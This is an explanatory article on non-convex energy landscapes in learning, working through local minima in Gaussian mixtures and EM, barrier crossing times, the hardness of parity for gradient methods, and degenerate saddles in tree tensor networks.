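# Non-convex energy landscapes: why some learning problems are hard, and what landscape maps show

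## What is an energy landscape, and when does its shape make learning fail?

In machine learning, an energy landscape is the graph of the function that a learning algorithm is meant to minimize. This function, called the energy, loss or cost, assigns a number to every setting of a model's parameters. The number is low where the model fits the data and agrees with the learner's prior assumptions, and high elsewhere. The set of all settings is called the model space. If a model has two parameters, the landscape is a surface whose height at each point is the energy. Nobody can picture the landscape of a model with a million parameters, but it still has valleys, ridges and flat stretches, and their layout determines where a search for the lowest point ends.

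The vocabulary comes from chemistry and physics, where the coordinates are the positions of atoms. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, applied it to learning, with the cost function in place of potential energy and the parameters in place of atomic positions. Most physical landscapes cover the states of a single system, but Pavlovskaia, Tu and Zhu (2014), in *Mapping Energy Landscapes of Non-Convex Learning Problems*, work with landscapes over models, so each point is a different hypothesis about the data. Ideally, one of these hypotheses is the true model that generated the data, and learning succeeds when the search ends at or near it.

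### A landscape with one parameter

Suppose a meter measures only the square of an electric current. The true current is 2, the reading is 4, and the learner has to recover the current x. A natural energy is

E(x) = ¼(x² − 4)²

which is the real-number version of a minimal example in a survey of non-convex problems by Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*. The energy is 0 at x = 2. It is also 0 at x = −2, because both currents give the same reading. Halfway between, at x = 0, it is 4.

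The standard search method is gradient descent, which computes the slope at the current point, takes a step downhill in proportion to the slope, and repeats. Here the slope is x(x² − 4). From x = 1, with a step of 0.1 times the slope, the search moves to 1.3, then 1.60, 1.83 and 1.95, and settles at 2. From x = −1 it settles at −2. Both are local minima, points lower than all those near them, and both are also global minima because no point is lower. All positive starting points form the basin of the minimum at 2, and all negative ones form the basin of the minimum at −2. A path from one basin to the other must climb to a height of at least 4, which is called the barrier. A search that starts at exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero, and one that starts a millionth away takes about forty steps to move well away from 0.

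A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. People like these bowl-shaped functions, Zhang and colleagues note, because every point of zero slope is a global minimum, so descent cannot stop anywhere else. The current example is not convex because the line between its two minima stays at height 0 while the graph between them rises to 4.

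Now give the learner a prior preference for currents near +2. The energy gains a second term:

E(x) = ¼(x² − 4)² + ½λ(x − 2)²

The regularisation strength λ sets how much the preference counts relative to the fit to the data. With λ = 0.75, the slope factorises into (x − 2)(x + 0.5)(x + 1.5). The right answer at 2 still has energy 0. The bottom of the other valley is now at −1.5, with energy 5.36, and the ridge between the valleys is at −0.5, with energy 5.86. Gradient descent cannot make even the 0.50 climb from the bottom of the bad valley to the ridge. If the starting points are spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 42% of searches end at the wrong current.

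When λ rises above 1, the bad valley disappears and every search reaches 2, even though the function does not become convex until λ = 4. Convexity is therefore sufficient for descent to succeed, but not necessary.

### Where non-convexity comes from

One common source of non-convexity is multiplying unknowns together, as many models do, for instance when they represent a table of data as the product of two smaller tables. In the smallest case, the task is to find two numbers, u and v, whose product is 4, with energy (uv − 4)². The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both perfect, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), has product 6.25 and energy 5.06. A landscape is not a bowl if the average of two perfect answers has higher energy than the answers themselves.

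This landscape also has a saddle, a point of zero slope from which some directions lead up and others down. It lies at (0, 0), where the energy is 16. Moving to (1, 1) lowers the energy to 9, and moving to (1, −1) raises it to 25. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual test for telling a saddle from a minimum. A point of zero slope is a minimum if the landscape curves up in every direction, and a saddle if it curves up in some directions and down in others.

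Interchangeable parts and hidden variables are two further sources, and a Gaussian mixture model has both. It describes data as coming from several clusters, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It generates each data point by picking cluster j with probability wⱼ, then drawing the point from a Gaussian with mean μⱼ and covariance Cⱼ, which sets the cluster's spread. The learner gets the points without the cluster labels and has to recover all the parameters, written Θ. Pavlovskaia and colleagues begin with four clusters on a line, which need four means, four variances and four weights. The weights must sum to one, so the model space has 11 dimensions.

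Their energy for data points z₁, …, zₘ is

E(Θ) = − Σᵢ log f(zᵢ | Θ) − log P(Θ), where f(z | Θ) = Σⱼ wⱼ G(z; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

and G is the Gaussian density. The first term is minus the log likelihood. It is small when the model gives high probability to the points that actually turned up. The second is minus the log of the prior probability of the parameters, which penalises models that looked implausible before any data came in. In their study the prior combines a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for proportions, over the weights with a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, its counterpart for means and covariances.

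A prior on the covariances is needed here to keep the energy from falling without limit. If the centre of one cluster sits exactly on a data point and its standard deviation σ shrinks, the density at that point grows like 1/σ. Each tenfold shrinkage then lowers the energy by another 2.3, while the other clusters keep the energy of the remaining points moderate. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, as *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) explains, and near such a collapse the usual algorithm converges to it extremely fast. An inverse Wishart prior adds a term to the energy that grows like 1/σ², which is faster than the logarithm falls, and *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves that the penalised likelihood stays bounded. The problem still arises in recent work, and *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for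 finite mixture regression models* (2026) handles it with a variance penalty of the same form.

Hidden labels make the energy non-convex. If every point were labelled, and the spreads and weights were known, the energy would be a sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its own cluster. That sum is convex, and it is lowest when each centre is at the average of its points. Without labels, each point contributes roughly its squared distance to the nearest centre, and which centre is nearest changes as the centres move. For example, if two equally common clusters are centred at −3 and 3 with standard deviation 1, a data point at 3 contributes 0.69 to the energy, leaving out a constant, when the fitted centres are either (−3, 3) or (3, −3). Halfway between those two settings, where both centres are at 0, it contributes 4.5.

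Those two good settings are the same solution with its clusters listed in a different order. A mixture of four clusters has 24 such copies, and Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, note that permuting the labels changes neither the energy nor the nature of the solution. A learner may end in any copy, so these extra minima do no harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a family of problems in which the only local minima are copies of the truth, and the energy curves downward at the points balanced between copies, so a slight push restarts the search. They add that symmetry alone does not guarantee this. Gaussian mixtures with three or more clusters, for example, also have bad minima.

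### Plateaus and flat minima

The usual search method for mixtures is expectation-maximisation (EM). It computes the probability that each data point belongs to each cluster under the current parameters. Then it moves each cluster's centre to the average of all the points, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to that cluster, and repeats. Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, show that this update to the centres is gradient descent with a separate step size for each centre. EM therefore stops at the same places as gradient descent.

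In their formula, the slope for centre j is the average over the data of ψⱼ(x)(μⱼ − x), where ψⱼ(x) is the probability that point x belongs to cluster j. Suppose one centre is ten standard deviations from every data point, and each point has some other centre within one standard deviation. Then ψⱼ is about 3 × 10⁻²², and the slope for the stray centre is practically zero. The energy is still high, because one cluster is unused and the others have to fit all the data. This is a plateau, and plain gradient descent stops there. EM divides by the total of the ψⱼ, which is also tiny, so its step is large enough to bring the stray centre back among the data in a single move. How much a plateau slows learning therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the landscape.

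A flat minimum has little slope, like a plateau, but its energy is low. It appears, for example, when the learner fits more components than there are clusters. Two components can then share one cluster, and some changes to them barely affect the fit. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) describes how such flat directions slow standard gradient methods near a solution, even after they have found the mixture's overall structure. There, the methods need extra time to refine their estimates, whereas a search on a plateau has not found the structure at all.

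### A wrong lowest point, or a right one out of reach

Learning can fail because the lowest point of the landscape is not the true model, or because it is the true model but the search does not reach it.

The example of the current shows how different these are. If the true current is still 2 but the learner's prior mistakenly favours −2, then with λ = 0.75 the lowest point is −2, with energy 0, and the valley near the true value bottoms out at 1.5, with energy 5.36. Plain gradient descent from x = 1 returns 1.5, which is nearly right, while a perfect search returns −2, so better optimisation makes the answer worse here. Once λ exceeds 1, every search ends at −2, however good it is. Noise in the data also moves the lowest point, though often by less. With no prior, a reading of 5 instead of 4 moves it from 2 to 2.24.

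A model that is too simple for the data has the same effect, and Liang and Klein found this in grammar learning. They wanted EM to learn a grammar from 7,424 short Wall Street Journal sentences without seeing their correct parses. As a test, they started it from parameters estimated using the correct parses. As EM ran, the likelihood rose but the parses became less accurate. The search had started at the best available approximation of the truth and moved downhill away from it, with no barrier in the way. Liang and Klein split the total error into four parts. Three concern where the lowest point lies: the model family cannot express the truth, different settings predict the same sentences, or the sample is too small. Only the fourth, optimisation error, concerns a search that stops too early.

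Gaussian mixtures are a clean example of optimisation error. Chen and Xi consider a learner with unlimited data, the right number of equally weighted clusters and the right variance. The energy then equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and is zero when they agree. The true centres are therefore a global minimum, and neither the data nor the prior can cause a failure. But with three or more clusters there can be other local minima, such as one with a single centre for two clusters and two centres for a third. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) proves that these minima can be arbitrarily worse than the true centres.

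When an experimenter knows the true model, comparing its energy with that of the model the search returned helps to tell the failures apart. If the returned model has lower energy, the true model is not the lowest point, and more searching will not help. If it has higher energy, the search missed a lower point. More data helps with a misplaced lowest point, and Liang and Klein found that it also somewhat eased the trouble with local minima.

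Both failures can occur in the same problem, at different signal strengths. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2023) studies the recovery of a hidden list of N numbers from a noisy table of their pairwise products. The landscape has two minima that are mirror images of each other, two maxima, and 2N − 4 saddles. When the signal strength ρ is below 1, gradient descent reaches the lowest energy, −1 per number, but the point it approaches has almost no correlation with the hidden list. When ρ is above 1, the lowest point is informative. At ρ = 2, its energy is −1.25 per number and its correlation with the hidden list is 0.87. But a random start has hardly any component in that direction, so the energy first approaches −1 per number and falls below it only after a time that grows like the logarithm of N. This delay is mild, since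 the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. In other landscapes the wait is far longer, or a barrier prevents the search from ever reaching the lowest point.

Most of these failures come from three landscape shapes. Many minima of similar energy can compete, so the answer depends on where the search starts. A single wrong minimum can dominate, so almost every search ends in it. Or the landscape can be so flat that the search has no slope to follow. Pavlovskaia and colleagues found the first two shapes within a single learning problem when they drew its energy landscape maps, which are tree diagrams of the valleys and the barriers between them. The minima multiplied when the prior was too weak, and a wrong minimum dominated when the prior was too strong. At strengths in between, the true model was easy to learn.

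## How do local minima trap a learning algorithm?

A local minimum traps a search because every small change to the parameters raises the energy, even when a large change would lower it. An example is the Gaussian mixture minimum in which one centre covers two clusters and two centres share a third.

### One centre for two clusters

Suppose three equally common clusters lie on a line at −5, 5 and 100, each with standard deviation 1. The algorithm is given everything except the three positions. It has placed one centre at 0, between the nearby pair, and the other two at 100. Anyone looking at a plot could fix this by moving one centre from 100 to 5 and the one at 0 to −5, but gradient descent and EM both leave the centres where they are.

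The centre at 0 accounts for nearly all the points in the nearby pair of clusters. Points around 5 pull it right, points around −5 pull it left, and the pulls cancel. Moving this centre to 1 raises the average energy per data point by 0.33. The two centres at 100 split the distant cluster's points, and both sit at the average of those points. Moving one to 99 and the other to 101 raises the average energy by 0.04. The badly fitted points around 5 exert almost no pull on the centres at 100. A point at 5 is 5 units from the centre at 0 and 95 units from those at 100, so its probability of belonging to a centre at 100 is about 10⁻¹⁹⁵⁴.

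Moving one of the two centres at 100 a long way towards the other data would lower the energy overall, but the energy rises first. Each centre carries a third of the model's probability, so when one leaves 100, the density there halves. This raises the energy of each point near 100 by log 2, or 0.69, which is 0.23 averaged over all the data. The energy then stays nearly level until the moving centre reaches about 10, where it becomes closer to the points around 5 than the centre at 0 is, and the energy falls steeply. The trap has energy 10.62 and the right answer 2.52, so the energy has to rise by 0.23 on this path before it can end up 8.1 lower than it started.

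*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, by Chi Jin and colleagues, proves that such traps exist using clusters at −R, R and γR, where γ is a large number. The proof draws a box around the bad configuration, with the correct answer outside the box. When the third cluster is far enough away, the energy on every wall of the box is higher than at the bad configuration, so the box must contain a local minimum. The energy gap between this trap and the correct answer grows roughly as R²/3, so the trap can be arbitrarily bad. The same argument works for three or more clusters. It showed that unlimited data does not always remove the bad minima, which answered a question the computer scientist Nathan Srebro had posed ten years earlier.

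Such a trap does not occur with two equally common clusters. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, proved that the landscape then has only two minima, which are the same solution with the labels swapped. This result requires on the order of d log d samples in d dimensions.

### How often random starts fail

A common way to start EM is to pick M data points at random as the initial centres. If there are M equally common clusters, the picks can fall in M^M equally likely ways, and M! of those put exactly one centre in each cluster. The chance of such a start is M!/M^M, which is 0.22 for three clusters and 0.00036 for ten. With ten clusters, a learner would need about 2,800 random starts on average to get one centre in each cluster.

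However, EM can recover from some imperfect starts. In the example with clusters at −5, 5 and 100, three picks can fall in 27 ways. If two land in the pair at −5 and 5 and one lands in the distant cluster, EM finds the right answer, even when those two land in the same cluster. If all three land in the pair, the one closest to the distant cluster takes that cluster's points and moves to them. EM gets trapped only when at least two picks land in the distant cluster, which happens in 7 of the 27 cases, or 26% of the time.

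Recovery becomes much less likely when clusters come in nested groups. Jin and colleagues built a mixture whose clusters form two groups very far apart, each of which splits into two smaller groups, and so on down to single clusters. They proved that if each of the two groups gets at least one starting centre, EM never moves a centre from one to the other. A successful start must therefore put the right number of centres in each half, then in each quarter, and so on, apart from rare starts that put them all on one side. Their bound on the chance of a successful start is about 0.20 for 8 clusters, 0.02 for 16 and 0.0002 for 32. With M clusters, EM fails on these mixtures with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM) for some constant c, so the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with M.

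The theorem concerns mixtures designed to be difficult and does not give a failure rate for ordinary data. It does show that random restarts can be unreliable even with plentiful data and clear separation. Jin and colleagues also proved the result for gradient descent. They showed that, from a random start, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a saddle that curves downward in some direction, so the failures come from bad minima.

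### What the bad minima have in common

Chen and Xi proved that when clusters are far enough apart, every bad minimum has much the same structure. Some centres each cover several clusters alone, sitting near the average of those clusters. Others share a single cluster. A few may also lie so far from the data that they fit almost nothing. Several centres never jointly cover several clusters at a minimum. Suppose two centres both sit at 0, between clusters at −5 and 5. Moving each centre a small distance δ away from the other lowers the energy by about 12.5δ² per data point in the two clusters, so the configuration is a saddle and a slight push separates them.

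Chen and Xi also showed that, for three equally spaced clusters on a line, the centre covering two clusters lies almost exactly at their midpoint, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the squared separation grows. Those two clusters are always neighbours.

A bad minimum therefore locates some clusters correctly and merges others. Chen and Xi suggest keeping the correct ones and searching again for the rest. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) proves a similar result for k-means, a simpler method that assigns each point entirely to its nearest centre. The main weakness of Chen and Xi's theorem is how far apart the clusters must be. In their worked case, the required separation grows as the seventh power of the number of clusters. They did not look for the smallest separation that would suffice, and they suspect that messier minima appear when clusters overlap.

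### Escape by fitting extra centres

Since the harmful minima leave some clusters without a centre of their own, one remedy is to start with more centres than clusters. With ten equally common clusters, the probability that random picks reach every cluster is 0.00036 for ten picks, 0.35 for 23 and 0.95 for 50.

*Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this idea works for m well-separated clusters of similar weight. With on the order of m log m centres, a gradient version of EM recovers the true mixture from a random start with high probability, and the time and number of samples it needs grow only polynomially. This was the first guarantee of its kind for more than two clusters. The algorithm also re-optimises the weights of the centres at every step, which is a convex problem. Surplus centres either share a cluster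 or lose all their weight.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with five clusters, the algorithm got stuck with five centres but found the true clusters with ten or fifteen. They also ran 35 random starts for each of many combinations of clusters and centres. The success rate rose with the number of centres, and the algorithm began to succeed at close to m log m centres for m clusters. The theorem's separation condition is demanding because the distance between clusters must grow with the square root of the dimension times the number of fitted centres. Zhou and colleagues expect that later work can weaken this condition.

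Extra centres can remove the trap, but they also flatten the minimum, which slows the final stage of learning. When two centres share a cluster, moving both in the same direction by δ raises the energy in proportion to δ², but moving them apart raises it only in proportion to δ⁴. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* models this shape with x² + y⁴. On that function, gradient descent with a step of 0.1 times the slope needs about 375 steps to bring y from 0.1 down to 0.05. The paper avoids this slowdown by alternating ordinary steps with Polyak steps, whose length depends on how far the energy is above its minimum. Along the flat direction, each Polyak step multiplies y by 3/4, so three are enough to halve it.

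### Why basins and barriers matter more than the number of minima

A landscape with ten independent parameters, each with a right valley and a wrong one, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minima, only one of which is right. If the right valley catches 99% of starting values for each parameter, about 90% of searches succeed. If it catches half, about 0.1% succeed. The number of minima is the same in both cases, so the size of the right basin decides the outcome. Basin size also depends on where searches start and which algorithm runs, which is why Pavlovskaia and colleagues record how often each algorithm ends in each basin.

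Barrier height matters once the search has some randomness, because noisy steps sometimes carry it over a barrier that stops plain gradient descent. The typical wait is roughly

time ≈ exp(barrier / noise)

At noise 1, crossing a barrier of 5 takes about 150 steps, and crossing a barrier of 20 takes about 500 million. Berglund and Gentz (2008) state the rule for weak noise in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*. The wait also depends on how sharply the landscape curves at the minimum and at the pass. For example, a pass that is broader from side to side shortens the wait (*Kramers' law*, 2011). Curvature usually matters much less than the exponential effect of barrier height, but the standard formula for the curvature factor breaks down when the landscape is flat in some direction at either place.

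In the three-cluster trap, the estimated wait grows exponentially with the number of data points. With ten points from each cluster, the climb of 0.23 per point adds up to a barrier of 6.9, and the rule gives a wait of about 1,000 steps at noise 1. With 100 points from each cluster, the barrier is 69 and the wait is about 10³⁰ steps. These figures are rough because they leave out the time a centre spends wandering across the plateau. More data can make this trap harder to leave, even though it helps put the lowest point in the right place.

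Low barriers, by contrast, let many minima act as one. Pavlovskaia and colleagues drew 70 points from a mixture of four clusters and plotted the energy with only two of the means free to vary. Several of the minima were shallow and resulted from the small sample. A barrier of 0.5 slows a search with noise 1 by a factor of only 1.6. In *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces*, Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018) studied landscapes over images with far too many minima to list. They grouped minima separated only by low barriers, because a noisy search moves freely within such a group but takes a very long time to leave it.

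Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, has this kind of noise because it estimates each slope from a small random sample of the data. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) derived how long the algorithm takes to reach the global minimum. In the simplest case, the noise in the escape rule equals half the step size times the variance of the slope estimates. Doubling the step size then halves the exponent, which would cut a wait of 500 million steps to about 22,000.

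One experiment used a landscape with three minima in a row. The search started in the middle, with the global minimum at one end and a deep local minimum at the other. The direct route avoids the deep local minimum, but some runs fall into it first, and the time they need to climb out makes up most of the average. Over 500 runs at each step size, the average time grew exponentially as the step size shrank, at close to the predicted rate. A trap can therefore slow a search even when it does not lie between the start and the goal.

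### A single neuron with many minima

An early result on neural networks shows that the error of even a single artificial neuron can have many local minima, though we may learn little about ordinary data from their number. The neuron multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a transfer function, in this case the S-shaped logistic function, whose output lies between 0 and 1. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that n training examples can produce as many as ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima in the squared error, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Ten examples with two inputs each can produce 25.

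In one example, a neuron has a single weight and two training examples. An input of 10 should give 0.55, and an input of 0.7 should give 0.25. The best weight is about 0.01, with energy 0.06. Another minimum, at −1.57, has energy 0.30. There the neuron fits the second example perfectly, but its output for the first is near 0 and hardly changes when the weight changes slightly. To get from this minimum to the best weight, the algorithm has to cross a ridge where the energy is 0.32. If a neuron has more inputs and each training example uses only one of them, the energy is a sum of separate one-dimensional energies, one for each weight. The total number of minima is then the product of the numbers for each weight.

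Auer and colleagues also showed that the bad minima disappear if some setting of the weights fits every example perfectly. They also disappear if the learner replaces the squared error with a loss matched to the transfer function, which makes the energy convex. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data could produce exponentially many minima.

Mei and colleagues answered part of that question. They kept the squared error and studied noisy yes-or-no labels generated by a single neuron with an S-shaped transfer function. For well-behaved random inputs, on the order of d log d samples are enough to leave only one local minimum, and gradient descent converges to it quickly. With enough typical data, the landscape can therefore have a single local minimum even without a perfect fit.

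Extra neurons help, much as extra centres do. Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, adapted the construction to a ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. With a single neuron, a random start almost always lands in a bad basin. With a layer of k neurons and d inputs, the chance of this is at most 2d(3/4)^k, which is under 4% for 100 inputs and 30 neurons. They stress that this result concerns only the starting point, since descent may still move into another basin.

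*Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) notes that learning even a single neuron remains computationally difficult without assumptions about the inputs. With such assumptions, *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that works even when an adversary corrupts labels, and its error stays in proportion to the corruption.

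*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies two ReLU neurons learning to match the output of two other ReLU neurons. With Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, every point of zero slope where both learning neurons have nonzero weights is a global minimum or a saddle, so none of them is a bad local minimum. When training starts from small random weights, the two neurons first move towards a saddle where they do the same job, and only later separate to learn different ones.

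## Can learning be hard when there are no bad local minima?

Learning can be hard even without bad local minima, because a search can spend most of its time on a plateau. The standard example is the parity function, which labels a string of n bits according to a hidden subset of its positions. The label is +1 if the number of ones at those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. The learner gets random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings, which in effect means finding the subset among 2ⁿ possibilities.

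### Why the gradient carries almost no information

Suppose the hidden subset is {1, 2, 3} and the learner guesses {1, 2}. The guess gives the right label when bit 3 is 0 and the wrong one when it is 1, so it is right for exactly half of all strings. The parities of any two different subsets also agree on exactly half of all strings, because flipping a bit that belongs to only one subset switches them between agreement and disagreement. A guess with 29 of 30 hidden positions right is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss.

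Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. They fixed the parameters w and asked how much the gradient changes when a different parity generates the labels. If H is the set of candidate targets and F_h is the energy when h is the true one, then

average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − ∇F̄(w)‖² ≤ G(w)² / |H|

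where ∇F̄ is the gradient averaged over all the candidates, and G(w)² is an upper limit on the mean squared size of the gradient of the model's output.

For squared error, the proof splits the gradient into two parts. One depends only on the model and the inputs. The other consists of correlations between the true label and the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter. A fixed function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets, because its squared correlations with them add up to at most its own mean square. The average squared correlation over |H| targets is therefore at most that mean square divided by |H|.

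For 30 bits, |H| is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset has a typical size of at most G/32,768. A learner that estimates the gradient from m random examples makes an error on the order of G/√m, so it would need about a billion examples to distinguish the useful part from the noise.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on the problem, using one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons, which is more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance level for as long as they could reasonably train. The bound holds for every architecture, including deeper and wider networks.

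However, the bound concerns the average gradient at one fixed point. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the bound does not by itself prove that stochastic gradient descent fails. The right algorithm can even reconstruct the parity from gradients computed on individual random inputs. The difficulty therefore depends on whether the learner can use single examples or only averages over many.

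### Averages and equations

The computer scientist Michael Kearns proved a more general limit for learners that use only averages. In his statistical query model, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman describe in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, the learner can ask how often a random labelled example has some property, such as having its first two bits equal and a positive label. It receives an answer correct to within a tolerance τ, and never sees individual examples. Averaging about 1/τ² examples is enough to answer a query.

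Kearns proved that no algorithm of this type can learn parities efficiently. It would need either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any polynomial in 1/n. The reason is again that the answers hardly depend on the hidden subset. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, someone who doesn't know the subset could give an answer that is within tolerance for all but a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ of the possible parities, so each query rules out almost none of them.

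Gradient descent fits this model because each component of the gradient is an average of a quantity computed separately for each example, and a computer obtains that average only to limited accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits less well, because its errors come from the examples it happens to draw, whereas an adversary may choose the errors in a statistical query. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between SGD and statistical queries "tenuous" and note that SGD can learn parities if it trains a certain highly artificial network.

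They therefore proved limits for ordinary SGD directly. In a network's first layer, each update adds a multiple of the current input to a neuron's weights. If the average gradient is close to zero, these updates resemble a random walk with no preferred direction. The overlap between the weights and any particular direction in d dimensions then stays at about 1/√d. Barzilai and Shamir used this to show that standard SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions, which are a continuous relative of parity, if the number of examples is polynomial in d.

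Even so, parity with clean labels is not a hard problem. The hidden subset can be written as unknown bits c₁, …, cₙ, where cᵢ is 1 if position i belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2, where odd sums equal 1 and even sums equal 0. With three bits, for example, the strings 110, 011 and 111 might have odd, odd and even counts. Adding the first and third equations cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the subset is {1, 3}.

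This procedure, Gaussian elimination, solves the 30-bit problem from about 32 random examples on average. The obstacle is therefore specific to gradient descent and other methods that rely on averages.

The procedure fails when labels are noisy, because adding examples together also combines their label errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(½)ˢ, which is 50.05% for ten labels. Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that adds fewer examples together, but its running time is 2^(O(n/log n)), only slightly better than trying all 2ⁿ subsets.

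### A model with hard targets and no bad minima

Kearns's theorem does not show where on the landscape gradient descent gets stuck. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a model called a tree tensor network. This model generalises the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another and so can compute only linear functions. In a tree tensor network, each node of a tree combines the vectors from its children. The combination is linear in each vector separately but not in all of them together, as the product xy is linear in x and in y separately.

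If the vector (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a node can compute AND, OR or any other function of two bits. A tree of such nodes can compute any logical formula that uses each input once. Parity is one of these formulas, so the model can represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently.

Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with energy 0. A parameter setting is minimum-norm if no other setting that produces the same output has a smaller sum of squared parameters. For example, if two neighbouring nodes are balanced, multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but the setting is no longer minimum-norm. The theorem applies to every realisable target, meaning one that some setting of the network reproduces exactly. It concerns the population loss, the squared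 error averaged over all possible inputs, rather than the error on a finite sample.

The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it may seem. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps stays among minimum-norm points if it starts at one, and a penalty on the squared parameters pulls other starts towards them exponentially fast. The condition is still necessary, because Furman and colleagues built a three-leaf network with a bad local minimum where the squared parameters add up to 14, although 8 would be enough for the same output. A path that never goes uphill always leads from such a point to lower energy, but it may first be flat for a long way, with no slope for a search to follow. Bad stopping points can also return if the target is not realisable, the loss is not squared error or the network contains a ring.

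The remaining difficulty lies at rank-deficient points, where at least one node does not use all the dimensions available on one of its connections. A second theorem shows that every point of zero slope that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient. Both theorems have been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI models wrote the Lean proofs, and Furman and colleagues checked that the formal statements matched their own. The work exposed a gap in the case where the target is zero everywhere, and they then closed it.

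The proof of the first theorem also explains why a way down, though it always exists, can be hard to find: it may begin almost level. The proof changes each node in a connected group of N nodes by a small amount t along the node's unused dimensions. If even one node stays as it was, the changes cancel out and the output does not change. If all N change together, the output changes by an amount proportional to tᴺ, and with the right choice of direction the energy falls in the same proportion. For t = 0.1, tᴺ is 0.01 when N is 2 and 10⁻¹⁶ when N is 16.

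### Strict and degenerate saddles

A saddle is strict if the energy curves downward in at least one direction. Suppose the energy near the saddle is −s², where s is the distance moved in that direction. The slope is then proportional to s, so s grows exponentially in a search that continuously follows the slope downhill. If the search starts at a distance of one millionth, it reaches a distance of 1 in about 7 units of time.

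*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the matching rule for ordinary gradient descent. With step size η and downward curvature γ, the escape takes about 1/(ηγ) steps times a logarithm. Ge and colleagues' guarantee of fast escape relies on the distance from the saddle growing in this way. Random noise pushes the search slightly off the saddle, and the slope then carries it farther away.

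At a degenerate saddle, the energy has no downward curvature and falls only with a higher power of the distance s. The slope near the saddle is so weak that small displacements hardly grow, and the guarantees of fast escape no longer apply. The same escape takes about 333,000 units of time if the energy falls as −s³, and 125 billion if it falls as −s⁴. Furman and colleagues cite a proof by Anandkumar and Ge that merely finding a point with no descent up to the fourth power can be NP-hard, even for well-behaved functions.

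Parity has a severely degenerate saddle. In a tree tensor network for the parity of all n bits, set every entry of every node to ½. The output then gives "even" and "odd" equal weight for every input. This network has found how common the two answers are, but nothing about how they depend on the bits. Furman and colleagues proved that the slope here is zero and that, for any nearby setting θ,

E(θ) − E(θ₀) ≥ −C ‖θ − θ₀‖^(n/2 + 1)

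where θ₀ is the saddle and C is a constant. They call this a saddle of order at least n/2. For 32 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the energy by at most C × 10⁻¹⁷.

The exponent comes from the shape of the tree, which has n/2 leaves with two input bits each and a root that outputs the answer. The remaining error at θ₀ is a pure parity pattern. Any change that leaves a leaf or the root untouched has zero correlation with this pattern, so at least n/2 + 1 nodes have to change together. Furman and colleagues suspect that the true order is n − 2, which agrees with their numerical checks for 4 and 8 bits.

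This result describes one point on the landscape of one target, and it does not prove that training passes near that point. Furman and colleagues present degenerate saddles only as a possible cause of the hardness, and they add that noise might still move training off such a saddle if escape routes are common enough. Their explanation does agree with the gradient bound, since in both cases knowing only part of a parity does not lower the loss.

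### How long the first plateau lasts

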